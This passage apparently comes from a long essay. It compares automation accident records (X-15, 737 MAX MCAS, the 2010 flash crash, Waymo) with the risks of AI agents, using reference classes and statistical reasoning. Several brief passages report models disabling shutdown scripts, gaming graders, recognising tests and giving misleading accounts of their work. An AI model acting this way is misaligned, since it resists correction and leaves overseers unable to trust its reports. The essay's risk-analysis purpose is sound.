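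The number of fatal accidents in a single year depends heavily on the source. Boeing lists three for 2025. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* gives the airline trade association's count, which covers more types of aircraft and includes eight fatal accidents with 394 deaths. Boeing and Airbus also leave out Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025 and killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified the cause. Fourth-generation jets made about 21 million flights in 2025 alone, so one more accident would raise their ten-year rate only slightly.

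None of these figures measures how often autopilots fail. Of the 36 accidents that Boeing lists for 2025, ten were tail strikes on landing, and only one description mentions an autopilot. It disconnected on a United Airlines 787, the aircraft's altitude then changed abruptly, and one person was seriously hurt. When an autopilot fails and the pilots recover, there is usually no accident to count. Suppose an autopilot fails dangerously once in 100,000 flights and crews recover 99.9% of the time. The accident rate would be one in 100 million flights, but without the pilots it would be a thousand times higher.

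### Robots and trading programs

Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 41 robot-related deaths in American workplaces from 1992 to 2017, fewer than two a year. In 78% of the cases, the robot struck someone while moving under its own power, and many of the victims were doing maintenance on it. Industrial robots normally work behind fences, and maintenance gives people a reason to go inside. Nobody recorded how many hours people spent within a robot's reach, so the low total could mean that robots are safe to be near or just that people are seldom near them.

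Regulators publish no comparable accident rate for automated trading, only investigations of the worst failures. In August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, where orders meant for the new program started an old one that Knight had stopped using years before. The old program should have stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares, but engineers had moved the code that counted them. Without this feedback, it sent millions of orders in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

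### The X-15's adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. Its control surfaces had almost no air to push against at the top of a flight and a great deal on the way down, so one of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. Its sensors measured how fast the aircraft was rotating but did not directly measure the air's density, so the controller raised its gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, then kept the gain near that level. Flight Research Center's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* describes tests at altitudes up to 354,200 feet.

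On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams was flying the X-15 when an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the controls. He had switched one instrument to show roll, apparently misread it as sideslip, and steered the nose further from the direction of travel. The control room had no display of the aircraft's heading. A flight controller told Adams all was well 36 seconds before he reported being in a spin.

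The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, upside down in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate violently. The air was thickening quickly, so a gain that had suited thin air was now too high. The control surfaces swung between their limits at their maximum speed of 26 degrees a second. Because they could move no faster, they lagged behind their commands, which made the oscillation worse. The oscillation also kept the controller from lowering its gain. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet, and Adams died.

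Human error was the main cause of the spin, but the controller's oscillation prevented a recovery that might otherwise have been possible. Nobody could have diagnosed the oscillation in the seconds available. But engineers had encountered problems with the limited speed of the control surfaces before the system first flew.

The accident board recommended putting a heading display in the control room and screening future pilots for vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Those changes dealt with the human errors, but the controller's weakness took longer to address. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* recounts how researchers learned hard lessons about trading stability for performance and turned to adaptive systems that they could show to be stable.

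*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* describes the accident as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish a fatal accident rate because it doesn't include the number of flights under adaptive control.

### The 737 MAX

MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX, followed a simple written rule. The aircraft's large engines tended to push its nose up when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air was already high. A vane on each side of the nose measured this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that reading was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal tail for up to about nine seconds to push the nose down.

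On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a replacement angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees too high. Normally the reading would have fallen as the nose came down, and MCAS would have stopped, but this reading stayed high whatever the aircraft did. A thermostat with a thermometer stuck at 15 degrees would keep heating a room in the same way. The captain could cancel each nose-down push with switches on the control column, but MCAS started again five seconds later. He did this more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

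Two other switches would have stopped MCAS by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. The day before, a different crew had used them on the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the faulty vane also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. In its safety analysis, Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds, although a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator.

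After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots about the switches. An FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the fleet kept flying while Boeing worked on one. On 10 March 2019 a vane failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew used the switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel that moves the tail. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

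Regulators then grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States. The revised MCAS compares the readings from both vanes and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. The FAA also required simulator training.

Airbus classes the 737 MAX as a third-generation jet, so its comparison counts two crashes that automation helped cause under the less automated group.

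### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, though the main trading programs seem to have worked as their owners intended. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its program measured how many contracts had been traded in the previous minute and was set to sell 9% of that number, whatever the price.

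According to the joint report by the two US market regulators, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of these contracts and then traded them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

All this resale counted as volume, so it made the selling program sell faster. Suppose other traders exchange $V$ contracts a minute and each contract the program sells leads to $m$ contracts of trading, including the first sale. If the program sells $s_t$ contracts in one minute, in the next it sells

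$$s_{t+1} = 0.09\,(V + m\,s_t).$$

With $V = 10{,}000$, sales settle at about 990 a minute if $m = 1$ and about 3,200 if $m = 8$. If $m$ is above about 11, sales keep growing until the program runs out of contracts or something else stops it. The designer could not have found this by testing the program in isolation, because $m$ depends on other people's programs.

The price of the futures fell by more than 5% in less than five minutes. People had little time to understand what was happening, and many firms stopped trading while they checked whether their data were correct, which left even fewer buyers. The exchange's own software then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon afterwards. Individual shares took longer to recover. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent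 a share, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

How much each party contributed is still disputed. The futures exchange denied that the fund's program was to blame, and a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with orders he meant to cancel. The pause helped without anyone first having to work out who was responsible. Regulators later introduced pauses for individual shares, and then price bands that block trades too far from recent prices. They also required brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange. Knight Capital's loss came after this rule took effect, and the regulator fined Knight for breaking it.

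### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the people in such cases are badly placed to help. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Better automation makes it harder for operators to monitor a process and to take over from the controller. Even a motivated person cannot watch something that hardly ever changes for more than about half an hour without missing things. Operators who rarely control a process by hand lose the skill, yet they need more of it than before because they take over only when something has already gone wrong.

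Suppose an autopilot hands a difficult emergency to its pilots once in 100,000 flight hours. A pilot who flies 20,000 hours in a career has an 82% chance of never facing one. If engineers make the autopilot ten times more reliable, the chance rises to 98%, and the few pilots who face the emergency will have had no practice outside a simulator. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on training.

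A good controller can also hide a fault from the person watching it. The proportional-integral heater from earlier needs 20 units of heat to hold a room at 20 degrees. If a window seal slowly fails, the heater's output gradually rises to its maximum of 25 units while the thermometer still shows 20. The temperature falls only once the room needs more than 25 units to stay at 20 degrees.

The crash of Air France flight 447 closely fits Bainbridge's argument. In June 2009, over the Atlantic, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the fly-by-wire system's stall protection stopped working because it had no reliable airspeed readings. One pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, the crew did not recognise the stall, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the pilots had had no training in flying by hand at high altitude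 with unreliable airspeed readings.

Cars with partial automation have the same problem. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising these cars is monotonous and wears down drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust them too much. Bainbridge's argument is about people and barely depends on how the machine works, so it probably applies to those who supervise AI agents. It may apply more strongly to them, because Bainbridge also pointed out that nobody can check a computer's decisions as they happen if the computer decides faster, or uses more information, than a person could.

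### Driverless cars

Waymo's cars need no supervisor at the wheel. Neural networks trained on driving data handle much of the driving, alongside maps and checks that engineers wrote, but the cars do nothing except drive. Their safety record helps to separate the effect of learning from the effect of generality, because if learning alone made a system unsafe, these cars should be unsafe too.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.67 crashes involving an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. They had about 3 crashes involving a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the estimated 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The figures include crashes that were other people's fault.

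The human rates come from police reports for the same areas. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) used the same general approach for the first 56.7 million miles.

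Since Waymo chose this method, an outside check is useful. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the same insurance institute, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took the opposite approach to unreported crashes. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless cars and kept only the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than human drivers' rate of police-reported crashes. They thought Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 of its 64 crashes.

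The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco.

| Injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2022–2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |

Waymo's figure for human drivers is more than five times that of Teoh and colleagues. The allowance for unreported injuries explains a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use, while Teoh and colleagues cover the whole urban area. Even with the figure less favourable to Waymo from each column, 0.67 for Waymo and 1.27 for people, Waymo's would be 47% lower. Waymo therefore seems to have an advantage, though its size is uncertain.

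In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly above the human rate, but it was based on only three crashes. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the comparison does not show that Waymo drives better than a careful, sober person.

Deaths are the biggest gap in the evidence. Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average US driver. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, and its mileage has since grown greatly, but Waymo agrees that it still has too few miles to judge deaths separately. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That rate would mean only about six over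 Waymo's 271.3 million miles, so only a large difference could be distinguished from chance.

Some critics also complain that outsiders cannot see the raw data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that anyone can download Waymo's crash reports, and that independent reviewers have occasionally found errors in them. The complaint is fairer about Waymo's competitors. IIHS notes that they do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Any good safety record therefore applies only to Waymo, not to driverless cars in general.

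Waymo's results are still strong evidence that a system with learned behaviour can be safer than people at a bounded task, but weaker evidence about how it handles conditions unlike those in training. The cars in these figures drove in cities with little snow, and they can request help from remote staff in confusing situations.

### Why accidents became rare

Much of aviation's success comes from design rules. Regulators require any failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. By Boeing's figures, the world's jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, so a failure at that rate would happen about once every 13 years across the whole fleet.

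Manufacturers cannot fly enough test hours to demonstrate such a rate, so they analyse how the parts could fail and make sure that no single fault can cause a catastrophe. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. MCAS relied on one sensor because Boeing had classed its unwanted activation as less than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would respond quickly. The rule against single faults was sound, but it did not apply to this hazard because Boeing had misclassified it.

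Engineers also limit a controller's authority, meaning how far it can move whatever it controls. MCAS could turn the tail by at most 2.5 degrees at a time, but it could act repeatedly, and two uncorrected activations would have taken the tail about as far as it could go. An AI purchasing agent with a limit on the size of each payment but not on the number of payments would have the same weakness.

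An interlock stops a machine automatically under a set condition, whatever the controller is doing. Examples include a gate that cuts a robot's power when someone opens it and the five-second trading pause in the flash crash. Interlocks work best where stopping is safe. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so aviation relies more on spare equipment and trained crews.

The remaining cause is repair after accidents. Independent investigators work out what happened, and regulators can then order changes to every aircraft of the same type. In the past, pilots often flew working aircraft into the ground without realising how close it was. Airbus credits better navigation displays and terrain warnings with much of an 87% fall in the rate of such fatal accidents between the second and third generations of aircraft. But the 737 MAX crashed twice before a fix was ready, and the airlines' association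 worries that late investigation reports are delaying improvements.

Engineers also need a way to check that a repair has worked. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because they sometimes passed stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing, and it planned to fix this with a software update. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after the company said the update was complete. The US road safety regulator is investigating why. The fault may not be in a neural network. If it is, engineers will not be able to confirm a repair by reading a corrected rule, as they could with MCAS, and will have to judge it by whether the cars stop for school buses.

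## When past failure rates apply to a new machine

Anyone applying an accident rate to a new machine must first decide which past cases to count. A Boeing 737 MAX that took off in early October 2018 belonged to several classes of flight at once. About one in 1.5 million of all jet departures since 1959 ended in a fatal accident. For third-generation jets, where Airbus puts the 737 MAX, the rate over the past ten years was about one in seven million. Flights by the 737 MAX alone were the only one of the three classes in which every aircraft had MCAS, but that class was much smaller and had no fatal accidents until Lion Air flight 610 crashed later that month.

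Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes with different rates, and the rates don't show which class to use. One common answer is to choose the narrowest class that still has plenty of cases, but hardly any cases may share the feature that matters. Having plenty of data doesn't remove the problem. The two estimates of human drivers' injury crashes in San Francisco differed by a factor of five, probably in large part because they covered different streets.

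Someone assessing an AI agent that does a company's purchasing could compare it with automatic stock-ordering programs, trading programs like Knight Capital's, human purchasing clerks or other AI agents. Clerks sometimes commit fraud, whereas an ordering program does so only if someone programs it to. People who disagree about whether AI is "just another controller" may be disagreeing about which of these comparisons to use.

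*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that the problem is easier for someone who makes many predictions at once, although statistics alone cannot solve it for a single case. An insurer with a million policies can check which ways of grouping drivers gave accurate forecasts. In the same way, companies will learn which past cases best predict an agent's everyday mistakes, such as paying an invoice twice, but they can't learn this for a catastrophe that happens once or never.

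### Swapping the new case with the old ones

To apply an old rate to a new case, we have to assume that the cases are what statisticians call exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose a crate of thermostats is equally likely to have come from a good production line, where 1% fail in their first year, or a bad one, where 10% do. The chance that the first thermostat fails and the second works is about 5%, and so is the chance of the reverse. The thermostats are therefore exchangeable, but they are not independent. Each has a 5.5% chance of failing, but once one has failed, the chance for the next rises to 9.2%, because the crate is now more likely to have come from the bad line. A record of old cases is informative about a new one in the same way.

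A thermostat from a different factory may not belong in the sequence. If that factory has a reputation for poor work, the old thermostat working and the new one failing is more probable than the reverse, so swapping the two thermostats changes the probabilities.

Two machines can be exchangeable for one kind of failure but not for another. Whether a neural network or a written rule ran each cooling plant would make little difference to a record of stuck valves. But it would be odd to treat a refinery controller and a language-model agent as interchangeable when recording attempts to avoid shutdown, because the controller cannot represent being shut down.

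Engineers have this difficulty even with much smaller changes. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) treats reliability as depending on a system's design, production, use and maintenance, so old data are often a poor guide once any of these has changed. Data from the new system would eventually outweigh the old data, but enough of it rarely arrives in time to matter. The paper recommends asking experts how much the change is likely to alter the old rate. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, discuss products with a good service history that a company wants to use in a new environment, including ordinary commercial parts intended for safety-critical jobs. The old record needs a separate argument before it applies, even though nobody in these cases claims that the new use is different in kind.

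### What a record with no failures can show

Even if all the cases are exchangeable, a clean record has limits. Suppose a machine has a probability $p$ of failing in each of $N$ independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

By the rule of three, after $N$ trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/N$. If 300 parachutes all open, the failure rate is probably below 1%, but a rate close to 1% would still worry most parachutists.

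Failure rates for rare catastrophes take much longer to establish. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of operation without one. The world's jets would need about 38 years to fly that many hours at their 2025 rate, and a single unit running continuously on a test bench would need more than 340,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion for flight-control software and other programs that lives depend on. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for over a million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

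Repairing each fault as it appears can take too long to reach the target failure rate. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examine, the software failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

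Engineers are confident in a one-in-a-billion failure rate mainly because they have analysed how the parts fail, and nobody can yet analyse a language model in that way. This weakens the continuum view's use of the record of past failures, because applying the low rate to AI means relying on an analysis of a different machine.

The rule of three also assumes the trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calls independence a central question in assessing software. If 300 tests are 30 groups of ten near-identical tests that pass or fail together, there are only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 10%. If a system recognises tests, as some AI models do, even many tests without a failure may reveal little about its behaviour in real use.

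### A small chance of a much higher rate

Someone can think that AI is probably like earlier controllers and still have reason to worry. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 90% chance that an AI system shares an old catastrophe rate of one in a million per year, and a 10% chance that its true rate is one in a hundred. The overall risk is

$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{100} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000}.$$

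This is about a thousand times the old rate, even though the person doing the calculation thinks the old rate is very likely correct.

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) apply the same formula to doubts about scientific arguments. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. They consider one in a thousand an optimistic figure for the chance that the argument is flawed. By one estimate, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

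Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument could often lower a risk estimate just as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can hardly go any lower. By the same reasoning, doubts about an argument that disaster is nearly certain should lower the estimate.

In the calculation for AI, the 10% possibility accounts for more than 99.9% of the total risk. Even if the old rate for controllers were a thousand times lower, at one in a billion, the total would still be about one in a thousand, so further evidence that autopilots are safe would barely change it. But the total depends heavily on the assumed new rate. If that were one in 10,000 instead of one in a hundred, the total would fall to about one in 92,000. Choosing a different new rate could produce almost any answer, and Ord and colleagues say that the corresponding term in their formula is usually the harder one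 to estimate.

The new rate therefore needs its own evidence. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found the evidence on AI systems that seek power for goals people did not intend "concerning but inconclusive". The review found many examples of systems exploiting badly specified goals, but few of goal misgeneralization and no public examples of misaligned power-seeking. Researchers have since seen models disable shutdown scripts and break promises when they believed the grader would approve. These results make the 10% easier to defend. They cannot establish the one in a hundred, because experiments designed to provoke a behaviour don't measure how often it would lead to a catastrophe in ordinary use.

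Ordinary use also provides some evidence, because a high new failure rate should soon produce failures. Here the evidence favours the continuum view. Suppose 300 such systems each run for a year without a catastrophe, and their results are independent. If the true rate were one in a hundred, the chance of this would be only about 5%. The probability that the rate is that high therefore falls from 10% to about 0.5%, and the overall risk falls to about one in 18,000.

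That update is valid only if the 300 systems could have failed in the way people fear, which refinery planners, for example, could not have done.

A risk of one in a thousand is also not enough to decide what to do, because the calculation leaves out the downsides of a precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

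### Carrying a result over by its causes

The calculation treats the old record as entirely relevant or entirely irrelevant, but only some parts of it may apply. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) provides a method for deciding which results from one population hold in another.

Their first example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older on average. With invented figures, suppose the treatment cures 30% of younger patients and 10% of older ones. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are in the younger group, the treatment cures 24% overall. If only 40% of New Yorkers are, the figure there should be 18%. In symbols,

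$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z),$$

where $P$ stands for Los Angeles and $P^*$ for New York, $y$ is a cure, $z$ is an age group and $do(x)$ means that researchers assign the treatment. The overall cure rate doesn't carry over, but the rate within each age group does.

This works only if the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities. Now suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age. Skill has no influence on the cure, but it tends to vary with age. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos and simply learn the language earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and adjusting it for skill would introduce an error. If they differ in skill because they differ in age, the result needs adjusting. The recorded data could be identical in both situations, so the researchers need to know why skill differs between the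 cities.

Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of the causes and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means assuming it is the same in both, and someone should be able to defend that assumption. If researchers mark every mechanism, they have to learn about the new population from scratch.

Their theorems concern the effects of treatments, but the idea is also useful for failure rates. A finding about controllers applies to AI to the extent that AI shares the causes behind it.

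**Operator complacency** should carry over well because, as Bainbridge explained, its cause is in people. As with age in New York, the overall rate may need adjusting. Suppose operators miss 5% of faults on busy shifts and 30% on quiet ones, and faults are equally common on both. If controllers' operators split their time evenly between the two, they miss 17.5% of faults. If supervisors of AI agents spend 90% of their time on quiet shifts, they would miss 27.5%. Even that may be too low, because an agent also writes reports on its own work and, unlike an autopilot, can give a convincing but mistaken explanation of what it has just done.

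**Sensor fault rates** carry over only in part. Ice blocks an airspeed sensor regardless of the software reading it, so engineers who connect a neural network to the same sensor can keep the old fault rate. But the effect of a fault depends on the software. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and a controller mishandles one such failure in ten, a dangerous event occurs once in a million hours. Replacing the controller with a learned policy doesn't change the sensor's failure rate, but the rate of mishandling needs new tests. For an agent that works with documents, even the sensor's failure rate is of little use, because the closest equivalent to a sensor fault is a false statement in a file, which someone can plant deliberately.

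**Repair after accidents** requires investigators to find the cause, engineers to remove it and every operator to adopt the change. AI developers can get a change to every operator faster than aircraft makers can, but finding and removing the cause is harder when the fault is in a network's parameters. If a model has learned to satisfy its grader, retraining it on the known failure may remove the behaviour only where a grader would detect it. The record of repair also comes from accidents that left regulators and engineers able to learn from them, so it gives no reason to expect improvement after a failure that people could not recover from.

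**Bounded harm** is the easiest to check because the limit comes from the design. A neural network that can change only a cooling controller's few settings has the same limit on the damage it can do as that controller, whatever goal it has learned. An agent with a web browser and a company credit card doesn't have that limit, so the small losses caused by cooling controllers can't be used to estimate the losses it could cause.

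A diagram for a language-model agent would therefore have marks on its goals, its response to unfamiliar inputs and its behaviour under supervision, but few on the people watching it or the pumps and valves it controls. This is more useful than a verdict on whether AI as a whole resembles a thermostat. However, whoever draws the diagram will not know to mark a mechanism they have missed.

### Counting an old record at a discount

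We are rarely certain about causes, so it would help to know how much weight to give an old record when the new conditions are only probably similar. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works this out for a driverless car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. Industry often counts either all of the old evidence or none of it, and the researchers wanted something in between.

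In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The assessor is also 80% confident, before any tests, that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 driving situations in each season. These beliefs fit many sets of probabilities, so the method uses the one that gives the least reassuring answer.

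The car then gets through 200 summer situations without a failure. With no winter record, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is below one in a thousand. A clean record in 1,000 winter situations raises this to 89.9%. About 120 summer situations would raise it as much, and the benefit of adding more winter situations levels off. The limit depends on the assessor's starting beliefs, including the 90%, so a longer winter record can't make up for doubt about whether winter is a fair comparison.

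The car in this example is the same in both seasons, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work. Going from a PID controller to a language-model agent is a far larger change than a software update. If even a change of season reduces the value of old evidence by a factor of about eight, a billion hours of safe operation by controllers may be fairly weak evidence about an agent's overall failure rate. That factor depends on one example's assumptions, though, and shouldn't be applied directly to AI.

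### Earlier claims that a technology was unprecedented

Defenders of the continuum view can reply that "this time is different" is a kind of claim with a poor track record, because people have called many technologies unprecedented and the predicted disasters mostly did not happen. One example, at least in Samuel's opinion, is Wiener's warning of 1960, which Samuel disputed that same year and still thought largely unjustified in 1981. Another is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, which Ord and colleagues used as their test case in 2008. The Large Hadron Collider has since run for years without harming anyone.

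Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tries to measure that record as part of a wider search for reference classes for superhuman AI. One class consists of inventions that seemed threatening when they were new. None has caused human extinction, so the estimate depends on what one assumes at the start. With the assumption that Freitas-Groff uses, the estimated chance of extinction from the next such invention, after $n$ harmless ones, is

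$$\frac{0.5}{n+1}.$$

The estimates range from 0.61%, which corresponds to about 81 past cases, to 6.33%, which corresponds to about 7. Freitas-Groff counts both individual inventions and broad categories of them, so the reference class problem arises again, and the same history can give answers that differ by a factor of ten. By the rule of three, 81 harmless cases show only that the rate is probably below about 3.7%.

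If any earlier invention had caused human extinction, nobody would be here to record it, so any list of past inventions will show zero extinctions. Smaller disasters would be better evidence, because people survive to count them. The list also depends on a subjective judgement about which inventions once seemed threatening.

Claims that an invention would transform society have a less one-sided record. Freitas-Groff estimates that between 1.25% and 17.8% of major inventions did, depending on the definitions. Most such claims were therefore wrong, which is a reason to start out sceptical and ask for specific evidence, but not to ignore that evidence once someone provides it. The claims about the four properties that set AI apart are specific enough for researchers to test. The claim that the collider might create a black hole was also specific, and physicists answered it with calculations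 rather than by pointing out that earlier machines had been safe.

### Forecasting without a reference class

The other reply, which Narayanan and Kapoor make in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is that nothing constrains a forecast without a reference class. They discuss a late 2022 tournament in which AI experts and forecasters with good track records spent months trying to persuade each other. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%. The experts' upper-quartile estimate was at least 100 times the forecasters' lower-quartile estimate.

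We can't use track records to decide which forecasters to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are equally good except that one never gives a probability below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell with reasonable confidence which was better. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate rare risks and still have an excellent reputation.

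This is a serious objection to precise figures for AI catastrophe, but it also applies to figures based on the controllers' record. Narayanan and Kapoor say that extinction from AI has no reference class, adding that this is "a matter of degree, not kind". If they are right, the low failure rate of autopilots is no better a basis for a number than the experts' guesses. Two of the best-known defenders of continuity therefore accept, for this one outcome, the claim about prediction that the difference-in-kind view needs, but they conclude that governments should not base policy on such numbers.

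Freitas-Groff argues that a reference class should begin a discussion, not end it. Critics complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps offering the class that suits it, but comparing the classes at least shows where a high or low estimate comes from. The estimated chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 ranges from one in 10,000 to one in six across the classes, and is higher for people who give more weight to what humans did to other species. Readers who find that comparison weak can discount the estimates that depend on it.

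A government also has to choose what to do about AI, even if it chooses to leave it alone. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this with the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in January 1986 although engineers had warned against flying in the cold. The engineers had no large trials to work from either. The paper argues that when a choice is unavoidable, decision-makers have to use rough and disputed probabilities because nothing better exists.

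Evidence about AI itself can also help constrain forecasts. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company first uses driverless cars on a small scale, cautiously estimates how long they will run without failure, and expands their use as the evidence grows. Developers could do the same with AI agents, adding tools and permissions in stages. Each stage would provide a reference class for the next, though developers would have to judge how much of the earlier record still applied after each new permission.
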